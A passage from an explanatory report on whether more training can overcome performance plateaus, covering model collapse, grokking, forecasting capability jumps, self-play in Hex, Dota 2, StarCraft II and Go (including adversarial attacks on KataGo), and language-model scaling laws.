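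At temperature 1, the formula predicts stability for any β above zero, and with no fresh data it predicts that the probabilities never change. Yet the models of Gerstgrasser and colleagues got worse under these conditions, with loss rising from 1.82 to 2.91. Higher loss is not the same as lower diversity, but by the argument about rare words, diversity would fall too. The formula misses this because it treats every dataset as infinitely large, so dataset size cannot affect its predictions.

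The theory does correctly predict that a lower temperature makes collapse much worse when new data replaces old. Truong and Truong suggest that accumulation works because it raises β enough to keep the system below the threshold. At temperature 0.3, β would have to exceed 0.7. But by the fourth generation the original stories were only 25% of the accumulated data, and the loss was still 1.75. Four generations may be too few for a full collapse, but the loss reached 5.82 in that time when each dataset replaced the last.

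Another problem is that the theory treats equal probabilities for every token as healthy, though a language model in that state would produce gibberish. If the fresh data were real text instead, then at temperature 1 the gap between the model's probabilities and the real ones would shrink to 1−β times its previous size in each generation, so the model's probabilities would approach those of real text.

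Truong and Truong's equation implies that this type of collapse can be reversed, although they describe it as irreversible and hold that late intervention fails. At temperature 1 the feedback disappears, and each generation moves a collapsed system a fraction β of the remaining distance back to the even state. With β = 0.10, the system would cover more than half the original distance in seven generations.

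## Sudden generalisation after a long plateau (grokking)

Some neural networks memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for a very long time, and then generalise almost perfectly with no change except more training steps. Researchers call this grokking, and it is the clearest evidence that more training under a fixed regime can produce a new ability.

### The first experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). In their best-known example, division modulo 97, the network trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations. It received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

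The network got almost every training equation right within 1,000 steps. On the half of the equations held out of training, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get almost all of them right. Its loss on these equations rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. A researcher who stopped at step 100,000, after training for 100 times as long as memorisation took, would have had good reason to think the network was getting worse.

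The delay depends on the amount of training data. On a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the possible equations. When the share was between 25% and 30%, each percentage point they removed raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, cutting the share from 30% to 25% means training for five to eight times as long, so within limits, more compute can make up for having less data.

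### What changes during the plateau

To find out what happens in the meantime, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it treats numbers as angles. In the simplest version, each number a becomes a turn of a × 360/113 degrees, and adding two numbers means adding their turns. For 100 and 20 the total is 382.3 degrees, or one full turn plus 22.3 degrees. That is the angle for 7, and 120 is indeed 7 modulo 113. The network gives each candidate answer c a score of roughly

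Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. It uses five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies. With only one, some wrong answer would always score 99.8% as high as the right one. When they deleted the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Deleting all the others slightly improved it.

Knowing the final method, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, internal quantities that change smoothly before the visible jump. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, so it measures how well the general method works so far. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training examples. If excluded loss is low, the network is still relying on memorised answers. The table shows the three phases of training in epochs, or passes through the training data.

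| Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs and does not use the five frequencies | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall and the weights shrink | High and flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It sheds the memorised answers and the weights shrink sharply | Drops suddenly |

The network had therefore learned the general method well before its test accuracy improved. Accuracy jumped only when the network removed the memorised answers, which had presumably been interfering with the general method on unseen pairs.

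### Why a penalty on large weights helps

Both the memorised table and the general method fit the training examples perfectly, so the examples alone do little to favour one over the other. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours whichever solution needs less total weight. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that memorising needs more weight with each added example, while the general method needs the same amount however many examples there are. Above a critical dataset size, the general method needs less weight and grokking should happen, but well below that size it should not, however long training lasts.

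This account led researchers to predict ungrokking, in which a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on too little data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that experiments confirmed this prediction. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) finds that larger networks grok with less data, so enlarging a network that is stuck because it has too little data might let it generalise.

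The penalty has to be the right strength. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), making it ten times stronger cut the average delay in a simple network from 220,000 steps to about 25,000. The best value for a transformer with a different optimiser was 5,000 times larger than for the simple network. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports that as the penalty on a tiny transformer of 11,856 parameters increased, the share of runs that grokked rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero.

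### Whether the regime stayed fixed

In these experiments, the objective, update rule and data source stayed the same and only training time grew, so grokking is a gain from scale under the classification set out earlier. It is also a qualitative gain, because the network went from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy on equations it had never seen.

A defender of Khanh and Hoa might reply that the late generalisation came from weight decay, a pressure for change that the researchers had built in. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages memorising). But weight decay applies from the first step, so it is part of the original regime. Power and colleagues also used no weight decay in their division run, which they set up to show how long generalisation can be delayed.

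A better reply is that these networks were never in a Pareto trap. During the plateau that Nanda and colleagues studied, the training loss stayed low and the weights kept shrinking, so training was still making progress on its objective. Only the test score was flat, and training does not use it. Grokking therefore shows that a long plateau in test results is poor evidence of a trap, but not that extra training can free a system from one.

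Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain why some networks need weight decay and others do not. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, without changing any of its answers. The loss depends on the softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If a wrong answer scores 17 points below the right one, it adds only about 0.00000004 times as much to the total, which a computer rounds away at the usual 32-bit precision. When this happens to all the wrong answers, the computed loss is exactly zero, the correct answer stops producing any adjustment, and generalisation stops. Networks with plenty of data generalise before the rounding sets in, but those with less data do not.

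Prieto and colleagues tried three remedies. Calculating the softmax at 64-bit precision postponed the failure and allowed some further progress, but did not help on the smallest dataset. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly let networks grok without weight decay when trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113, where the ordinary loss had left them at chance. Their weights grew substantially as they did so, so grokking does not require shrinking weights. Removing the part of each update that only scales up the scores let networks generalise without a long delay.

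The second and third remedies change the loss and the update rule, so they count as changes of regime. On the smallest dataset, longer training did not help but a new rule did, as Khanh and Hoa predict. However, a rounding error caused the stagnation, and the networks did not have to get worse before improving.

The delay depends a good deal on how researchers set up these experiments. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks like those of Power and colleagues. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) mathematically analyses a simple model that can grok without weight decay. Whether and when that model generalises depends on the initial weights, the strength of the pattern, the regularisation and the amount of data.

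### Delayed generalisation in language models

Language models usually see most of their training text about once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it before they generalise. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for similar delays in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped training passages by when the model's loss on them settled at a low level, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss had settled, and the delay was longer for harder material. Different groups improved at different times, so there was no single jump.

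OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through a selection of its components at every layer. As benchmark results improved, similar inputs came to follow more similar routes. Route similarity had an absolute correlation of at least 0.92 with test accuracy in all four subject areas, whereas training loss had almost no correlation with it in mathematics and code. These correlations were calculated from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly.

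In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise this study for testing the model only after extra fine-tuning and for defining grokking by training loss, without a separate validation set. They trained models of 35 million to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They compared pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with pairs whose phrase had not. On five types of grammar, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before they did on the others. The overall training loss fell smoothly and did not show when the models began to generalise each rule.

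Sudden changes also occur in much smaller models. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Its output changed from fragments to coherent words at a distinct point. This change was visible in vocabulary statistics but not in the loss curves.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from grokking that more training steps might help developers overcome the shortage of human-written text. The evidence for this is thin. The plan would require training on the same text many times, which neither Li and colleagues nor Muckatira and colleagues did. Longer training also helps only if there is enough data to make the general solution more efficient than memorising, and nobody has measured how much data that takes for most of what language models learn.

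### Predicting the jump

The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues cannot show during a plateau whether it will end, because they depend on knowing the method the network eventually learns. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Several researchers have since looked for signals that can be used before the jump.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how far apart a network's internal representations of different answers are, compared with the spread among examples that share an answer. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and this ratio passed a fixed threshold an average of 950 steps earlier. The size of the weights changed only after grokking. All eight runs grokked, so they don't show how often the signal would give a false alarm.

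False alarms are the main difficulty in predicting grokking. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) track how irregularly a network's confidence in the correct answers changes. An alarm based on this measure went off in four of five runs that grokked, with a median warning of 1,068 steps, but also in six of twelve that did not. On another set of runs, the same rule detected none of the networks that grokked.

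The most successful forecasts come from Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, and concern induction, a language model's ability to continue a repeated passage by copying what came next the first time. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous word or symbol, forms first. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, and the timing of this component predicted when each would acquire induction, with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. Across 80 runs, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, so a warning at step 5,000 would put it at about step 5,950, with a likely range of 5,550 to 6,800. A forecast based on training loss gave only 50 steps' notice.

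This method only works when a precursor is known, and most of the abilities that forecasters care about have no known precursor. Even a known precursor can develop without the ability it is used to predict. Howe built an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful for another purpose, and the method gave false alarms in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Adding a second signal, based on the model's behaviour, removed these false alarms. For grokking in modular arithmetic, none of the methods Howe tried gave useful warnings while keeping false alarms to 5%.

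Without one, the best evidence may be what happened in comparable runs with more data or more time. Ootani's tiny transformer failed to learn (a·b + c·d) modulo 10 in all ten runs that covered about 8% of the possible inputs, but succeeded in all ten that covered 30%. The failures came from a shortage of data, which is a matter of scale, rather than from a limit of the network. A single run is unreliable evidence, however. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which affects the order of rounding, 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure.

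These studies also don't show how often plateaus end, because researchers choose tasks on which the jump happens. Muckatira and colleagues began with 67 sets of grammar questions and discarded 27 because accuracy never reached 80% within 2,000 training steps. Power and colleagues' networks failed to generalise on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the equations. They stopped those runs at 100,000 steps, a point at which the division run had barely begun to improve.

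## Self-play in Hex, StarCraft, Dota and Go

It is hard to tell whether a plateau will end without knowing the best possible performance. That limit is known for some games, because a computer can work out perfect play on a small enough board. A program that reaches the limit cannot improve further, but other programs stall well short of their game's limit.

The programs discussed here learn mainly by self-play, that is, by playing against themselves. The opponent is always about as strong as the program, so the games stay at a useful level of difficulty. With more compute, the programs can play more games without anyone having to supply data.

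Self-play can also hold a program back. DeepMind's 2019 post *AlphaStar*, about its StarCraft program, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, and then rock again. Each version beats the last, but the program only cycles through the same three moves. Both players may also overlook the same kind of attack, in which case neither will use it and no game will expose the mistake.

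Fictitious self-play is one remedy for circling. The program trains against a mixture of all its past versions, so it can't succeed by exploiting only the latest one. This is a change of regime under the classification set out earlier.

### Hex, where perfect play is known

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose the game because its difficulty is easy to adjust and because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. All of them used AlphaZero, a self-play method from DeepMind that searches possible continuations with the network as a guide, then trains the network on the stronger play that results.

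Jones measured strength in Elo, the rating system used in competitive chess, in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. Perfect play was rated 0, so weaker programs had negative ratings.

On every board, even the best programs played no better than at random with very little compute. Past a threshold, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 points to the best rating, until it levelled off at 0, where the programs matched MoHex. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The 9×9 board therefore needed about 118,000 times as much as the 3×3 board, though this was still under three hours on one graphics card.

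These curves have two flat stretches with different causes. The upper one is the true limit of the game. More compute alone is enough to get past the lower one, and Jones estimates that the amount needed grows fourfold with each step in board size. A researcher with too little compute would see no sign that self-play works on Hex.

Between the two, strength rose smoothly, without the jumps Jones had wondered might occur when a network found some key insight. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won.

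Using more compute for search during a game can partly make up for using less in training. On the 9×9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. A program with ten times the training needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, down to the minimum of one position per move.

Neumann and Gros found similar regularities in AlphaZero agents playing Connect Four and Pentago (*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, 2022). Playing strength grew as a power of both network size and compute, with similar exponents in the two games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains how this relates to Jones's result. Strength here is a number γ, defined so that a player with γ = 3 beats a player with γ = 1 three times out of four. Elo is proportional to the logarithm of γ, so a steady gain in Elo for each tenfold increase in compute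 is a power law in γ. Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase would make γ grow roughly as compute to the power 1.25.

The best network size also grows as a power of the available compute, so developers need to enlarge the network as they train for longer. The curves Jones fitted to smaller boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones, whereas Khanh and Hoa's escape index can't yet make useful predictions.

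Hex is a clear case of scale working without a change in method. With more compute, Jones's programs went from playing at random to playing perfectly. Nothing could end the final plateau, because perfect play cannot be improved.

### Dota 2 and the case for scale

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. Players see only part of the map, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. A program that acts on every fourth frame makes about 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess.

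OpenAI's team ran PPO, an existing method, on a much larger scale, and the resulting system beat amateur teams. OpenAI (2018) wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that such long horizons would need fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a long task into smaller ones. The company concluded that researchers had underrated existing algorithms, at least when run "at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring".

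Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the finished system, OpenAI Five. It had 159 million parameters and trained over ten months. It used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ calculations a second. OpenAI Five lost both its matches against professionals at a tournament in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. (Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, which count as wins for the program.)

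The 2019 version beat the 2018 version in 99.9% of games, and OpenAI attributed the improvement to one major change, an eightfold increase in training compute. But in the ten months between the two versions, the developers also modified the system more than twenty times, changing the network, the program's inputs, the available actions and the version of the game.

A later experiment suggests that these modifications mattered a great deal. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. It used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the original total, and beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. The 2018 version had used roughly 100 petaflop/s-days, so two agents trained with similar amounts of compute differed greatly in skill. The comparison is imperfect because the older agent trained on an older version of the game.

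Rerun surpassed the plateau that OpenAI Five had reached, with the same objective, update rule and kind of experience, and less compute. The main difference was that Rerun had not trained under earlier designs. OpenAI Five's plateau resembles the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found in networks trained for a long time on changing tasks, though Berner and colleagues did not test for it.

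OpenAI Five also needed several things besides scale:

- **Extra rewards.** The program earned points for collecting gold, damaging buildings and other things that human players consider useful, as well as for winning.
- **Past opponents.** It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle any style that its current opponent doesn't use.
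- **Varied training games.** The developers randomised the heroes' starting strength, the items they bought and other conditions.
- **Restrictions.** The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules bought its items.

The extra rewards may not have been essential. In an early one-against-one version, a program rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly and partly levelled off midway, but still reached semi-professional level. In a small test of the full five-a-side game, a program with the same reward consistently beat a hand-coded opponent.

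Extra rewards can also cause a system to miss changes that help it win but leave the other rewards the same. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 particular parameters to zero let OpenAI Five beat the unmodified version about 55% of the time. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because it barely affected the total reward.

Some of the randomisation was meant to help training escape local optima. At one stage, all five heroes kept together on a single path, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. The developers began assigning heroes to different paths at random and penalising them for leaving. In a later test, training without the assignments went about equally well, so this apparent Pareto trap may not have needed a change of regime. The test covered only early training, so it doesn't settle whether the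 assignments helped later.

According to OpenAI, agents trained for several weeks with an expanded pool of up to 25 heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players when playing the new heroes. They were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time for the 2019 match. OpenAI suggested several possible causes, including too small a network, poorly matched opponents and too little training, so insufficient scale may explain the shortfall.

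Dota 2 is therefore less clear evidence for the benefits of scale than Hex. The program used PPO and self-play throughout, and it learned long-term strategies such as giving up its own territory to control the enemy's. But the developers kept changing other parts of the system, and training again from scratch led to a higher final skill level than continuing the long run.

### A league of opponents for StarCraft II

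StarCraft II is a two-player war game with hidden information and about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Its strategies beat one another in cycles, so plain self-play is riskier than in Hex. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also describe a difficulty that closely matches Khanh and Hoa's idea of a trap. If a program that fights well with ground units starts building aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will lose more often, so training steers it back to ground units. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of precise steps needed to use aircraft well.

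The DeepMind team used human games to get round this. Vinyals and colleagues report that their program, AlphaStar, first learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. Later training penalised it for straying too far from human play and rewarded it for following strategies taken from human games. In a simplified test, a version without human data reached a rating of 149, on a scale where a program that never acts is rated 0. A version trained only by imitation reached 936, and one that combined imitation, self-play and continued guidance from human games reached 1,540.

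AlphaStar then trained in a "league" with three types of agent:

- **Main agents** try to beat everyone. They play against their current selves and past members of the league, with extra practice against opponents they have forgotten how to beat.
- **Main exploiters** play against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

The exploiters periodically return to the network that imitates humans, so that they keep finding different strategies. The main agents choose many of their past opponents with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If p is 1, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time will meet them in about 7%, 33% and 60% of these games.

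Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices on one map, with one race and 10 billion training steps. The last column of the table gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest ones most often | 1,273 | 70% |
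| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 | not given |
| The same, plus both types of exploiter | 1,824 | not given |

Plain self-play did almost as well as the mixture in the ratings, but it forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions, which the ratings alone would not have shown. Jones warns that Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which need not be true in games with circular strategies.

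Adding exploiters raised the rating by another 284 points. Exploiters change the regime by supplying a new source of experience, so this is good evidence that changing the regime helped. It doesn't show that plain self-play had reached a ceiling, since no run in the comparison lasted longer than 10 billion steps. A league also trains more agents, which takes more compute unless each agent gets less.

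The full league had 12 agents, each training on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. Imitation alone had placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players. After 27 days of league training it was in the top 0.5%, and at the end it was on average in the top 0.15%, so longer league training was still improving its play.

When Vinyals and colleagues doubled the number of actions the program could take per minute, its rating in the simplified test fell from 1,540 to 1,411. They suggest that it may have focused more on refining small-scale tactics and less on learning varied strategies.

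AlphaStar's human opponents played against an anonymous account, so the results do not show how well it would do against someone who had studied it and could play it repeatedly.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. Yet a specially trained opponent won 97% of its games against a 2022 version, even though KataGo was examining 4,096 positions per move and needs only 64 for superhuman play. The opponent's strategy was weak by ordinary standards, but it led KataGo to misjudge the safety of a large group of its own stones. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), people can understand and copy the strategy, and can easily teach novices to defend against it.

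Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who since December 2022 had started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the attack. The second was an arms race. In each of its nine rounds, KataGo trained partly against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images.

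The first two defences worked against attacks that KataGo had already met. After the first, it never lost to the original attacker. After the second, it beat the attackers from all earlier rounds in most games, provided that it searched at least 16 positions per move. New or retrained attackers still won often:

| KataGo version | Attacker | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
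|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, practice positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, practice positions | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more practice positions | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine-round arms race | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |

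The new type of attack took 6% as much compute as KataGo's training, and the separately trained attacker in the last row took less than 5%. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original. Humans find the differences subtle and all the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not transfer what it had learned from one variation to another.

More search made the attacks less successful but did not stop them, even at 65,536 positions per move. The transformer version lost to the same kind of attack, so the original network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may learn a method of judging groups that works in those games but fails in others.

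Under the earlier classification, extra search is a change of scale, training against attackers is a change of regime and the new network design is an engineering repair. None of them cured the weakness. The failure of extra search fits Khanh and Hoa's claim, but the change of regime gave only partial protection. The weakness doesn't look like a Pareto trap, because nothing suggests that KataGo would have to play worse for a while to learn a general defence. More likely, its opponents in training seldom exploit the mistake. Further training against attackers might still work, since Tseng and colleagues tested only limited amounts.

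KataGo's results also show how to recognise a plateau below perfect play without knowing what perfect play looks like. A perfect player that takes each side equally often can't lose more than half its games to any opponent, so a player that does has room to improve. KataGo's May 2024 version loses more than half its games to at least one opponent even with very deep search, and the final OpenAI Five lost more than 98% of its games to Rerun. A player that no known opponent beats more than half the time may still have room to improve, because a stronger opponent may not have turned up yet.

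## Larger language models and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Developers have relied on extrapolation to judge how much further language models can improve, because nobody can play a model against a perfect opponent or knows how well a perfect model would predict human writing. As developers add compute to pretraining, a model's predictions improve along a smooth curve, and from 2020 that curve was the main argument for building larger models. Late in 2024, journalists reported that the gains were shrinking. Sceptics could point to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles on which larger base models had made almost no progress in years. Since then, scores on the puzzles have risen from a few percent to nearly perfect, and pretraining has also started to improve quickly again.

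### What a scaling law predicts

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a base model's loss on text it has not seen falls as a power of the compute C spent on training:

L = kC^(−0.05),

where k is a constant. Under this formula, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

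The formula has no floor, but real text does, because even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a version with a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D. The table starts from the size of their model Chinchilla and multiplies both by ten at each step.

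| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.814 | 0.123 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.752 | 0.061 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.722 | 0.031 |

Each step uses a hundred times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by half as much. The later rows extrapolate far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and the minimum loss of 1.69 applies only to the mixture of text they used.

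These are diminishing returns in loss. The formula does not predict which additional tasks a model can do when its loss falls from 1.937 to 1.814.

### Abilities that seem to arrive suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of its examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training objective, since it only predicts text from left to right. Google's PaLM, also a left-to-right model but with 540 billion parameters and about eight times the training compute, later scored above chance. This suggests that neither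 the architecture nor the objective was the obstacle, although PaLM's training data also differed from GPT-3's.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that abilities often seem to emerge suddenly because of the way researchers score the test. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A test of 100 questions would probably show zero at first and then an abrupt jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored some of the same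 outputs with smoother measures, the jumps disappeared.

This criticism does not remove the gain. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and the larger model gets it right. The criticism matters more for forecasting, because a smoother measure could reveal progress during a flat stretch, much as internal measures do in grokking. But smoother measures may not always help. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that on some tasks models stay at chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even with smooth scoring.

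On other tasks, including eleven collected by a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize, scores fell as models grew. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested those eleven on models trained with five times more compute than any in the contest. Scores still fell steadily on only four tasks. On six, they fell up to a certain model size and then rose, probably because a medium-sized model has learned enough to follow a misleading cue but too little to do the task. For instance, it may judge whether a bet was wise by whether it paid off.

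The dip resembles the temporary loss in Khanh and Hoa's definition of a Pareto trap, and increasing scale alone was enough to get past it. But no single system had to get worse temporarily, because each point on the curve is a separate model whose training objective never got worse. A developer who compared only small and medium models would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about scaling.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives newer evidence on thresholds. It reports the loss of OpenAI's base models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning steps. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 across these models. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have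 predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the lowest achievable loss, which is unknown.

If so, the diminishing returns in the table above would not imply diminishing returns in what models can do. But the evidence for a causal link is weak. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that lower loss and better mathematics could go together simply because everything about these models keeps improving.

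### The plateau reports of 2024

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similarly disappointing models at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk that December, he said that pretraining in its current form would end because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. A year later he told Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was returning, now with very large computers.

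OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged 30 times as much for input text to GPT-4.5 as to GPT-4o, its standard model, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July. On a hard school mathematics competition, OpenAI reported scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for GPT-4.5. Its small reasoning model o3-mini, which it had trained by RL to work through problems at length before answering, scored 87.3%. Scaling up pretraining still improved results, but RL improved them more at a much lower price.

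Part of the apparent plateau came from developers' choices. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the best models barely improved on GPT-4 in this period mostly because OpenAI built GPT-4's successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

OpenAI's loss figures fit this history. Mowshowitz reads the company's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the drop in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. OpenAI attributes the steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation by its own models.

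This curve is hard to interpret. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the numbers. OpenAI also has not said how much of the improvement came from scale. The models are still trained to predict the next token, but a new optimiser or a new source of text would count as a change of regime under the classification set out earlier.

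Sutskever was therefore right that the next large gains would come from a different kind of training, but he announced the end of pretraining too early. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in progress on an index built from many benchmarks to April 2024, seven months before the first reports of a plateau. According to Epoch AI, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

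### Four years near zero on ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule, such as "let the objects fall" or "keep only the largest shape". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes with every puzzle, so memorised answers are little help.

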